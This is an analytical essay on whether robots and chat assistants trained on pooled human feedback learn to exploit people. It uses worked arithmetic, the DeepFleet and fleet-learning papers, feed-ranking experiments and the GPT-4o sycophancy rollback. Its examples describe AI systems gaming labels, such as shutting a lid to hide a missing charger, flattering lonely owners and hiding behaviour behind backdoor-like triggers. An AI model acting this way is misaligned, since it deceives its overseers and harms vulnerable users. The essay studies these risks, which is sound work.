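*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes models that learn from the pooled movements of hundreds of thousands of robots to predict what the robots will do next. The training data include each robot's position, heading and destination, and whether it is carrying anything. Nobody has to label an episode as good or bad, because the robots' later movements show whether a prediction was right.

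The researchers also measured how well the models predict congestion. They define congestion delay as

(t_total − t_free) / t_total

where t_total is the robots' actual travel time and t_free is the time they would need if they could pass through one another. If a trip takes 100 seconds and would take 80 on an empty floor, the delay is 20%. On seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that they had kept out of training, the most accurate model's estimate of the delay was off by 3.4%. An error of that size would turn a true delay of 20% into an estimate of about 20.7%. The paper presents congestion delay as a stand-in for the kind of measure that Amazon wants its models to predict and "eventually optimize".

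Workers' pace does not enter this formula or the models' description of a robot, so a model trained this way has no incentive to hurry anyone. It may still affect the people who pick items from the shelves, because with less congestion the next shelf arrives sooner and they have less time to rest between shelves.

That could change if Amazon optimized a broader measure. *DeepFleet* lists higher throughput among the aims of coordinating robots, and where people do the picking, throughput depends partly on how fast they work. A system that optimized orders per hour could therefore gain by delivering shelves at whatever rhythm made people work fastest. A completed order is a physical result, like a folded towel, but a system optimizing for it can still have an incentive to influence people if they help produce it.

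Fleets have also learned outside warehouses. Wang and colleagues cite mobile robots that learned to sort waste in office buildings through reinforcement learning. *OpenBot-Fleet* (2024) describes 72 small wheeled robots that crowd workers operated in homes. Each robot used a smartphone to sense its surroundings and uploaded its records to a central store. The navigation policy trained on those records succeeded more than 80% of the time in unfamiliar homes. Driving through a home is much simpler than working in one, but the project shows that a fleet can learn from data collected in homes without learning what residents like.

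### What copying successes selects for

One objection to this view is that filtered imitation selects for whatever earns a good label, which may not be good work.

Suppose a fleet packs phones and the robots use a certain tactic in 1% of episodes. Operators label 90% of those episodes good, compared with 60% of the others. If each new version copies the good episodes exactly, each round multiplies the tactic's odds by 90/60, or 1.5. The odds start at 1 to 99, so after n rounds they are 1.5ⁿ/99. The tactic's share of episodes reaches about 37% after ten rounds and 82% after fifteen.

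The tactic may be to wiggle the charger until it drops into its compartment, and 90% of those boxes are complete. Or the robot may shut the lid early, so that an operator who looks only at the closed box can't tell whether the charger is inside. Suppose this completes only 50% of the boxes but hides four fifths of the failures. The operator then approves the 50% that are complete and another 40% that aren't, which again makes 90%.

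| Round | Share of episodes with the tactic | Labelled good | Complete boxes if the robot wiggles the charger | Complete boxes if it shuts the lid early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 37% | 71% | 71% | 56% |
| 15 | 82% | 84% | 84% | 52% |

An engineer who sees only the labels can't tell the last two columns apart, because the fleet seems to be getting better in both, even though it is getting worse in one.

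Defenders of the view can reply that this selection does no harm while the label tracks the task. The condition can be made more exact. Let s be the share of episodes in which a tactic does the job properly, a the chance that the operator approves a proper job, and f the chance that the operator approves a bad one. Then

P(good label) = s·a + (1 − s)·f

If a and f are the same for every tactic, and a is larger than f, the tactic that does the job properly more often also earns more good labels. Copying then favours better work even if operators make mistakes. For example, if operators mislabel one episode in ten at random, they approve 82% of the episodes with wiggling and 58% of the others. The odds of wiggling then grow by a factor of 1.41 each round instead of 1.5, so random mistakes only slow the improvement. The harm comes from tactics that raise f by making bad work look good.

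By this standard, the labels in *Learning from Fleet Experience* are probably sound. The operators who label the episodes also reset the scene, which means unpacking any packed phone box, so they would probably notice a missing charger. In a home, nobody routinely checks a robot's work this way.

Real training is also less predictable than the arithmetic. When the researchers switched off the search for moments similar to failures, so that 16 robots copied their successes at random, success at packing phones fell from 79.2% to 64.2%. Copying successes is guaranteed to raise the share of good labels only when updates are small and the data is fresh, and the robots were learning from a store of older episodes. A rare trick might therefore spread more slowly than the example suggests, or disappear, but so might a rare improvement.

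With the search on, success reached 86.7%. The search compares only images and joint positions, so it would work the same way whether an episode failed because the charger fell or because a customer was in a bad mood. If customers supplied the labels, training would concentrate on the moments before their complaints. It would then copy whatever other robots had done in similar moments before getting approval, which would sometimes mean hiding bad work more effectively rather than doing better work.

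Unlike filtered imitation, the method of Wang and colleagues limits how much training can raise an action's probability. It multiplies the probabilities in a fixed reference policy by exp(Q/λ), with λ set to 2. If the critic assigns values of 0.9 to one action and 0.6 to another, the target raises the odds of the better action by a factor of exp(0.3/2), or about 1.16. This factor does not compound from round to round, because the reference policy stays the same. With the same advantage, an action that the reference policy would choose 1% of the time would rise to only about 1.2%, however long training went on. A tactic that requires many separate choices could gain more, because the factor applies to each of them. Still, a fleet with a fixed reference is less likely to turn a rare accident into a habit than one that copies its own recent episodes.

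The view that robot fleets optimize tasks concerns training. Its defenders need a separate argument about how a company chooses among finished releases, as in the laundry example.

### The cost of labels that track the task

The view is most doubtful as a forecast about homes, because paying operators to label episodes is expensive. In the 96-robot run, operators had to label about 24 episodes a minute, and all the robots were at one site. Suppose a company has robots in 100,000 homes and each does ten jobs a day. If an operator needs 30 seconds of video to judge a job, labelling all of them would take more than 1,000 people working eight hours a day. Some customers would also refuse to let strangers watch video from their homes. Customers' ratings would be much cheaper, and the company would get data on renewals and complaints for free.

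But a company does not need to label every job. Ten or eleven operators could judge a random 1% of jobs, producing 10,000 labels a day, slightly more than the 96 robots produced in their one-day run. That run taught the fleet only one task, so a household robot with dozens of tasks would need more labels or more time. Even so, a company with 100,000 paying customers could afford to use operators instead of relying on customer ratings.

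Software could also do some of the labelling. *Learning from Fleet Experience* cites a system by Ghasemipour and colleagues in which a model predicts how many steps remain until a task is complete. The system uses these predictions to reward the robots and detect success, so a fleet can practise with little human supervision. These rewards aren't based on how customers feel, so a robot would gain nothing by flattering them or making them depend on it. A policy could still learn to fool the model, for instance by shutting the lid on an incomplete box, and customers would then get worse work.

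Sensors and operators can also judge only some outcomes. A camera can show that a box is closed or a shirt is folded, but it is much less useful for judging whether a robot interrupted dinner, put things where their owner would look for them, or gave an elderly person too much help with something they wanted to do alone. For such jobs, a company has to ask the people who live with the robot or infer the answer from their behavior, so the label also reflects how people responded, as well as what happened to an object.

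## The case that pooling protects people better than learning home by home

A shared policy has to work across the whole fleet. Suppose one family laughs whenever its robot drops a spoon, and rates those jobs highly. A robot that learned only from that family would drop more spoons. In a fleet of 10,000 homes, the family's ratings barely move the average, and customers elsewhere give the robot lower ratings for the noise. On this view, pooling protects people because training can't fit the policy to one household's quirks or weaknesses. The company also has a single version to inspect, test and withdraw, rather than ten thousand that have each learned different behavior.

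Two remarks by Williams and colleagues support this view, although their paper isn't about pooling. They point out that a model can't target paid annotators individually, and the same is true of a policy that can't tell customers apart. They also expect that training a separate add-on to the model for each user would make the targeting in their experiments more severe. They didn't test this, but it seems plausible because a model that learns from one person doesn't have to work out which users are gameable, as their shared model did.

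Both remarks concern what a policy can detect about the person, which is separate from how many homes supply the data. The case for pooling is therefore much stronger for a policy that can't distinguish between homes than for one that can.

### What averaging removes

Suppose a robot sometimes stops a job slightly early and spends the time praising its owner. In 2% of homes the owner is lonely, and the praise raises the share of jobs marked good by 50 percentage points. In the other 98%, people notice the unfinished work and the share falls by 2 points. If the robot does this everywhere, the average changes by

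0.02 × 50 − 0.98 × 2 = −0.96 points

A policy that treats all homes alike scores lower with the tactic, so training removes it. A policy that can tell the homes apart can praise only the lonely owners and gain 0.02 × 50 = 1 point on average. Robots that learned separately in each home would also end up using the tactic in 200 of the 10,000 homes. So a pooled policy that conditions on the person loses the protection that averaging was supposed to give.

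The policy doesn't need to identify lonely homes very accurately to gain from the tactic. If it uses the tactic in a share h of the lonely homes and a share f of the others, the average changes by h − 1.96f points, so the tactic raises the average whenever h is more than about twice f. Williams and colleagues measured rates of 75% and 20% when their assistant had only users' replies to go on, and even at those rates the robot would gain about 0.36 points.

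Even a policy that can't tell homes apart will avoid a tactic only if the tactic loses enough approval in other homes to outweigh what it gains from lonely owners. With these effects, the tactic breaks even when 2/52, or about 3.8%, of owners are lonely. If 5% were lonely, it would raise average approval by 0.6 points, and the policy would use it on everyone. Pooling would then be worse than learning home by home, because the other 9,500 households would get unfinished work too. And if most people can't see the fault, as with dirty plates at the back of the stack, there is little disapproval to offset the gain.

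Averaging also removes things that a minority needs. Suppose 2% of homes have a wheelchair user, and putting the cups on a low shelf raises approval there by 50 points but lowers it by 2 points elsewhere. The low shelf reduces average approval, so the blind policy puts the cups out of the wheelchair user's reach. The owner could ask for the low shelf, but people don't think to ask for everything. A company therefore has a good reason to let its robots adapt to individuals, which makes a blind policy hard to rely on as a permanent safeguard.

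*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people's ratings of chat assistants favour agreement on average, using three sets of human judgements. A language model graded which reply in each pair agreed more with the user. The share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in a set from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries. Much of this preference for agreement was in cases where the user was right.

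These weak effects are encouraging for pooling, but the average depends on who is in the pool. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are probably the closer match to a robot company's customers, since they are real users choosing the reply they like, and averaging their votes doesn't remove the preference for flattery.

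### How much data a tactic needs

Pooling also changes what a fleet is able to learn. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give a common rule for comparing two versions of a product. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs about

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

observations, where σ² is the variance of a single observation. For a label that is either good or bad, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the share of good labels. To detect a difference of 1 point around 50%, a company therefore needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.01², or 40,000 episodes per version.

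The table assumes that each home gives the robot 20 tasks a day, split equally between the two versions, and that the labels are independent of each other.

| True difference | Episodes per version | Time in one home | Time in 10,000 homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 40,000 | About 11 years | About 10 hours |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 160 days | 23 minutes |
| 10 points | 400 | 40 days | 6 minutes |
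| 50 points | 16 | Less than 2 days | One task in each of 32 homes |

Training can move a policy slightly towards a tactic on much weaker evidence than a statistical test would require. But with too little data, the policy is about as likely to move away from the tactic by chance, so the formula is still a reasonable guide to when an effect will stand out from the noise.

The times are too short because labels from the same home resemble one another. A household that is easily pleased approves nearly everything, so its twentieth label says little that the first nineteen didn't. Let ρ be the correlation between two labels from one home, and m the number of tasks each home contributes. If each home keeps one version throughout, the formula that Zhou and colleagues derive for such data reduces to

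episodes per version ≈ (16σ² / δ²) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 5,000 homes on each version and ρ = 0.1, detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 tasks per home instead of 8, so the test takes almost two days instead of ten hours. With ρ = 0.2, the fleet can't detect the difference however long the robots work, because each extra task raises the number of tasks required by more than one. The company would need more than 16,000 homes in total.

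This is a practical problem for websites too. Zhou and colleagues at Apple describe a test that needed one week by the standard formula but four weeks once they allowed for correlation.

A company could reduce the problem by alternating both versions in every home, since an easily pleased household would be equally generous to each. But a version that changes people's habits will affect how they rate the next one. A single home can only compare versions by alternating them, and its ratings are also correlated over time, since a family having a bad week may mark down a whole run of jobs. Eleven years is therefore probably an underestimate.

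A robot learning alone can still detect large effects quickly. It needs only about 16 episodes per version to detect a 50-point effect, which takes less than two days. Keeping homes separate therefore doesn't protect a resident from a tactic that works this strongly on them, and these tactics should cause the most concern.

The two-day estimate assumes that the robot uses the tactic in half of its tasks. If it uses the tactic in only 1% of them, about eight examples are enough because the other tasks give a precise baseline, but collecting them takes 800 tasks, or 40 days. If it uses the tactic once in 10,000 tasks, a single home needs about 11 years to produce the same evidence, while the 200 lonely homes in the pooled fleet need 20 days. The fleet can use that evidence only if something the robots observe distinguishes those homes, because otherwise the losses in the other 9,800 homes hide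 the gain.

Once the shared policy has learned both the tactic and the cue, it can use them on a new customer on the first day. Separate robots would have to rediscover the tactic in each home, and many never would. So pooling matters for detecting small effects, which could not be detected from one home's data in any reasonable time, and for carrying a tactic from one home to others. It matters much less when a tactic has a large effect and a robot is already likely to try it. The same reasoning applies to useful discoveries, such as a safer way to pick up a knife, which is why companies want to pool.

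### One version to inspect

The argument from inspection is partly about testing time. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested each policy in 120 trials per task. If a trial takes five minutes, that is ten hours of robot time per task for one shared version. Testing 10,000 local versions as thoroughly would take 100,000 hours per task, and the company would have to repeat the tests whenever the robots learned something. It could test a sample, but a sample would probably miss a robot that had gone wrong in a way specific to its home.

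A fleet that is still learning may not have a single version either. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots working on the same task can run different versions of the policy as training proceeds. To benefit from inspection, a company has to stop the updates, test one release and send out exactly that release.

The release may still act differently with different people, and standard tests missed this in the single models that Williams and colleagues trained. A laboratory trial without residents would be even less likely to reveal how a robot treats a lonely person. A shared version has a clearer advantage in removing a harmful tactic, because the company can withdraw it from every home once somebody notices it. The same channel can also deliver a bad update to every home at once.

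Medical regulators already treat global and local updates differently. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-enabled devices get some future changes approved in advance. In a webinar on its *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials said that a maker's plan should state whether updates will be applied globally or locally. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, explains that local updates may depend on the characteristics of a clinic or an individual patient. The FDA does not rule out local updates, but it particularly encourages makers to consult it early if they plan local or automatic ones.

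European law is less helpful here. According to a European Parliament summary, EU machinery rules require outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. These are the parts that ensure safety functions, so the requirement would not obviously cover a robot that had learned to make its owner feel needed.

### Between one policy and ten thousand

Between one identical policy and complete separation, companies can choose from several designs that pool some of the learning and leave the rest in the home.

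In federated learning, each site trains its own copy of the policy on its own records and sends back only the changes to the parameters. A server averages the copies, usually giving more weight to sites with more data, and returns the result to everyone:

θ_new = Σ (n_k / n) · θ_k

Here θ_k is the copy from site k, n_k is the number of samples there and n is the total. The usual motive is privacy, since the examples needed to adapt a robot often come from people's homes and expose sensitive information (*FedVLA*, 2025).

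Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models*, provide some evidence that averaging the sites' models removes local quirks. They divided 40 simulated tasks among eight sites and compared federated training with ordinary training on all the data together. One policy with extensive earlier training succeeded in 97.5% of trials after federated training and 97.0% after ordinary training. When the researchers swapped the positions of objects, its success rate fell to 43.25% after federated training and 22.5% after ordinary training. As a possible explanation, they suggest that each site's copy had memorized where its own objects stood, and that averaging "keeps what the eight models share while canceling what they do not". The other two policies they tested did badly after the swap with either kind of training.

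On real robot arms, averaging also removed information the robots needed. With two sites, the federated policy succeeded in 55.0% of trials, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training. With three sites, it succeeded in 43.3%, compared with 67.8%. The arms were all the same model, but their calibration differed so much that the positions recorded for one wrist joint at two sites didn't overlap. The federated policy typically reached the right cube but then failed to grip or stack it properly.

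Federated learning keeps recordings in the home, but the policy can still learn to behave differently depending on who is in front of the camera. Suppose robots in some homes learn to praise owners who live alone. Robots in family homes rarely encounter such owners, so their updates do little to correct this behaviour. Averaging shrinks each update towards the tactic but doesn't reverse it, and the next round adds another. The company may also find the tactic harder to detect because it doesn't have the training episodes to check.

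A variation shares only part of the network and keeps the rest permanently in each home. The local part learns from one household, so this design permits conditioning on the person. For the policy with the least earlier training, Duan and colleagues found that it succeeded on each site's own tasks 85.75% of the time, compared with 75.25% for full federated training on all 40 tasks. But the shared part on the server scored 0% on its own in every arrangement they tried. A company using this design would therefore have no complete policy to test before release, and would lose much of the benefit of having one version.

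Another approach is to give every home the same base policy and a local adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the base policy's behavior. This is the kind of user-specific model that Williams and colleagues expected to make targeting worse. Because each adapter serves one household, the robot's behavior can depend on the person even if the base policy can't identify anyone.

Adapters can also carry tactics between homes, because much of what they contain is common to many users. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) found that 32 directions of change learned from one group of users' language model adapters, less than 1% of the available dimensions, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters. They then built a system that keeps a shared bank of adjustments and picks a combination for each user based on that person's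 history. It trains only eight numbers for each new user, while the private adapter they compared it with has 4.19 million. The shared system did better on every measure across six tasks of classification, rating prediction and writing.

None of those tasks involved winning a user's approval, and nobody in the study was trying to game anything. But the design shows how little a robot would need to learn in each home. If the shared bank contained a way of making lonely people feel needed, the robot could select it based on a new home's history, before any local training. The eight numbers are easy to store and reset, but a company could not test every combination, since even ten levels for each number would give 100 million. It would do better to inspect the shared bank, because the eight numbers could only select a harmful tactic that was already there.

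Finally, a company can leave the policy unchanged and give the robot a memory of the household. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a robot arm that makes sandwiches and remembers preferences from earlier conversations, which also contain irrelevant remarks. When people changed their minds, it followed the new preference in 20 of 24 steps. Remembering that someone dislikes ham is harmless, but Andriella and colleagues point out that over months a robot may also learn a person's routines and communication style. These could reveal who is easy to manipulate.

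Memory lets a robot's policy treat each person differently, because the remembered profile becomes one of the policy's inputs. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (2025) describes an extreme version. It contrasts training a separate policy for each user, which would reveal that user's preferences to the developer, with training a single policy that takes a user's password as an input. The robot adapts to people with the right password and behaves as before with everyone else. This protects privacy, but an inspector without the password would see only the ordinary behaviour. Williams and colleagues similarly point out that harmful personalization in chat assistants can look just like a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered only by a particular cue.

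Personal information can make a chat assistant more agreeable without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages from invented users that were written to invite agreement. Putting the user's profile immediately before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Conversations from a different invented user also increased it, so adaptation to the particular user does not fully explain the effect.

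*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how five models gave personal advice with and without a memory profile drawn from real conversations that 38 students had with a chatbot over two weeks. With a profile, overly agreeable advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. In a separate test of political explanations, two of the models reflected users' views more closely only when they had inferred those views correctly.

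The exceptions suggest that memory doesn't always make an assistant flatter people. They don't show what would happen if a company then trained the assistant on those people's approval. A written profile has one practical advantage over an adapter, because the household can read, correct and delete it.

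## What happened when feeds and chat assistants were optimized on pooled reactions

Feeds and chat assistants have already learned from the reactions of millions of people, so their record is the best evidence available on whether pooled training gradually leads systems to exploit users. Critics of feeds often conflate three claims: that ranking by engagement shows people things they say they don't want, that it changes what they want or believe, and that it harms them. Researchers have good evidence that feeds show people some things they don't want, mixed evidence that feeds change beliefs, and very little evidence that the ranking itself, rather than social media as a whole, makes people worse off.

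### What people say they want to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of the engagement ranking on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody saw the tweets before the survey. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked questions about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

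The table shows the differences between the engagement feed and the chronological feed in standard deviations, which measure how much tweets ordinarily vary. As a rough guide, a difference of 0.47 means that the average tweet in the engagement feed scores higher than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed, and a difference of 0.06 means that it scores higher than about 52%.

| What users reported | Engagement feed compared with chronological |
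|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Engagement ranking did worse than chronological order on political tweets but slightly better overall, by users' own account. A company that tracked only average satisfaction would have missed the problem with political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had also found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than without.

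Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from each person's roughly 20 tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and its tweets made readers happier. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side. The share of political tweets that attacked the reader's opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided.

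The third feed gives only a rough idea of what a company could do, because the researchers had about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked by engagement ranking. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed is not a neutral baseline either, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, as Milli and colleagues (2023) pointed out in a preprint of the audit.

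*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a feed can promote things people don't want. The researchers used a language model to label posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and compared the labels with the values that 715 American users of X said they held in the autumn of 2024. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (average correlation 0.30), but the values the ranking promoted correlated slightly negatively with their own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

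Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions recorded, yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose 30% of readers are predicted to like one post and 0.1% to reply to it. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, it scores 0.30 + 0.027 = 0.327. A post that only 10% are predicted to like but 1% to reply to scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37 and ranks higher, even if most of the replies are complaints.

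The researchers have not tested this explanation directly, and their labelled data on personal reactions came from only 149 people. If they are right, the problem comes as much from how heavily the feed weighted each kind of reaction as from the feedback loop itself. A feed that learned mainly from likes and reposts would have received signals much closer to what people say they value.

### What people believe

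Around the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to run the largest experiments on whether feeds change beliefs, using Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one that moved a random group of consenting users to chronological feeds. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge and polarization did not change significantly.

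The content of their feeds changed a good deal. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by a research centre at New York University, untrustworthy sources normally made up 2.6% of a Facebook feed, and the chronological feed raised that by 68.8%, to about 4.4%. It also cut uncivil posts by 43%, from 3.2% to about 1.8%. So the ranking had been filtering out some content from untrustworthy sources while promoting uncivil posts.

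Related experiments had similar results. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* reports that removing reshared posts for three months reduced people's knowledge of the news but did not significantly affect polarization. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization or turnout.

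Critics have raised several objections to reading these results as evidence that the feed algorithm is harmless. Bagchi, Grabowicz and their co-authors, whose criticism University College Dublin summarizes, point out that Meta changed Facebook's feed during the experiment. From about the start of November 2020, it made 63 emergency changes to make untrustworthy news less visible. For part of the experiment, Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing chronological feeds with an algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. This most directly weakens the figures on untrustworthy content, but it could also have narrowed any difference in attitudes.

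Another complication, noted in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), is that a chronological feed still contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and reshared. Someone who leaves the ranking therefore still receives much of what it promotes. A chronological feed may also be a poor alternative to test. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* takes the results as a sign that such feeds may not improve social media, which leaves open whether a better ranking would.

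In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) raised the deeper problem that turning an algorithm off may not undo its effects. In the summer of 2023, they ran an experiment on X without the company's help. About three quarters of their 4,965 participants had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

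| | Started on chronological, stayed | Started on chronological, switched to algorithmic | Started on algorithmic, stayed | Started on algorithmic, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
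| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Their views ended up close to those of people who had used the algorithm all along. Switching it off had no significant effect on these views. Neither switch significantly changed party loyalty or affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other one.

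Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following them. After seven weeks, even the chronological feeds of users who had switched contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had stayed. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways that explain the asymmetry. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove it, but people's reasons for choosing a feed are harder to measure. The effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and Independents.

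This is good evidence of influence but much weaker evidence of an incentive, because the experiment doesn't show whether X's algorithm promoted conservative posts because they attracted reactions or for some other reason, such as the preferences of X's owner. No one showed that the converted users became easier to engage, as the simulated users of Carroll and colleagues did. But the recommender did change whom people followed, and therefore its own later inputs, an effect that Krueger and colleagues had only simulated.

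Researchers have also tried to build better rankings. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Five alternative rankings promoted or added posts such as credible news and messages likely to appeal to both parties. Together they reduced the gap in warmth between people's own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. In an earlier ten-day experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down the feed and found an effect of 2.1 degrees.

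The result is fragile on its own. Stray and colleagues measured ten main outcomes, and if none of the rankings had any effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one positive result about 40% of the time. The agreement with Piccardi and colleagues makes chance a less likely explanation. Under the tested rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform.

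### Whether the ranking harms people

The same two field experiments are the most careful recent evidence on harm, and neither found that ranking affects well-being. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in life satisfaction in either direction. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being after six months, and participants given rankings intended to be healthier reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

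These results count against the idea that engagement ranking does large harm to the average adult. They are weaker evidence about social media as a whole, because everyone in both experiments kept using it. Gauthier and colleagues cite substantial evidence that internet access and social media have important negative effects. Stray and colleagues recruited only adults and could change feeds only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary ranking on their phones.

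Averages can also hide harm to a few users. Suppose a ranking lowers the well-being of 2% of users by half a standard deviation, a serious loss for them, and doesn't affect anyone else. The average falls by only 0.01 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues barely detected a drop in polarization of 0.027 standard deviations in more than 9,000 people. An experiment of that size would almost certainly miss the harm unless the researchers knew in advance which 2% to look at. The concern about gameable users is about this kind of minority, so the null results do little to settle it.

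### The GPT-4o update

Chat assistants are the closest existing parallel to a talking robot. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In this update it added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

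An invented example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can together favour flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.10 higher than a flattering one on the main signal, and the flattering reply scores 0.15 higher on thumbs. Adding thumbs at a weight of 0.3, with 0.7 on the main signal, still leaves the honest reply ahead, because 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.070 is more than 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. Now suppose a separate change halves the honest reply's lead on the main signal to 0.05. The honest reply would still win without thumbs, but with both changes its weighted advantage is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 against 0.045 for the flattering reply, so training favours flattery.

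OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. The offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, found no problems, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

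The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

This happened with real users and a commercial product, unlike the simulations of Williams and colleagues. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Pooling reactions from such a large and varied public did not cancel out the reward for flattery, presumably because a liking for agreement is common, not limited to a few households. Defenders of pooling can still point out that the repair was quick because OpenAI had one version to withdraw.

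There is less evidence about the causes. OpenAI gives no figures for how much the thumbs signal contributed compared with the other changes. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The company caught the problem partly because the change was so obvious. A version that was only slightly more flattering might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

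Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. The second change would matter more, because in April the company had a warning and overruled it.

### Chatbots designed to keep people talking

OpenAI says it did not intend the flattery, but other companies have openly aimed for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, in which Chai Research made its social chatbots more engaging. The company used records of user behavior to label replies automatically, and trained a reward model on those labels. The chatbot then wrote several candidate replies to each message, and the reward model rejected the low-scoring ones.

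In tests on groups of 10,000 new users a day, filtering the chatbot's replies made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention, the share of users who came back, by more than 30%. The underlying language model, GPT-J 6B, was small even then and didn't have to be retrained. A longer conversation may mean that a lonely person had a good evening or that they couldn't stop, and neither measure can distinguish the two.

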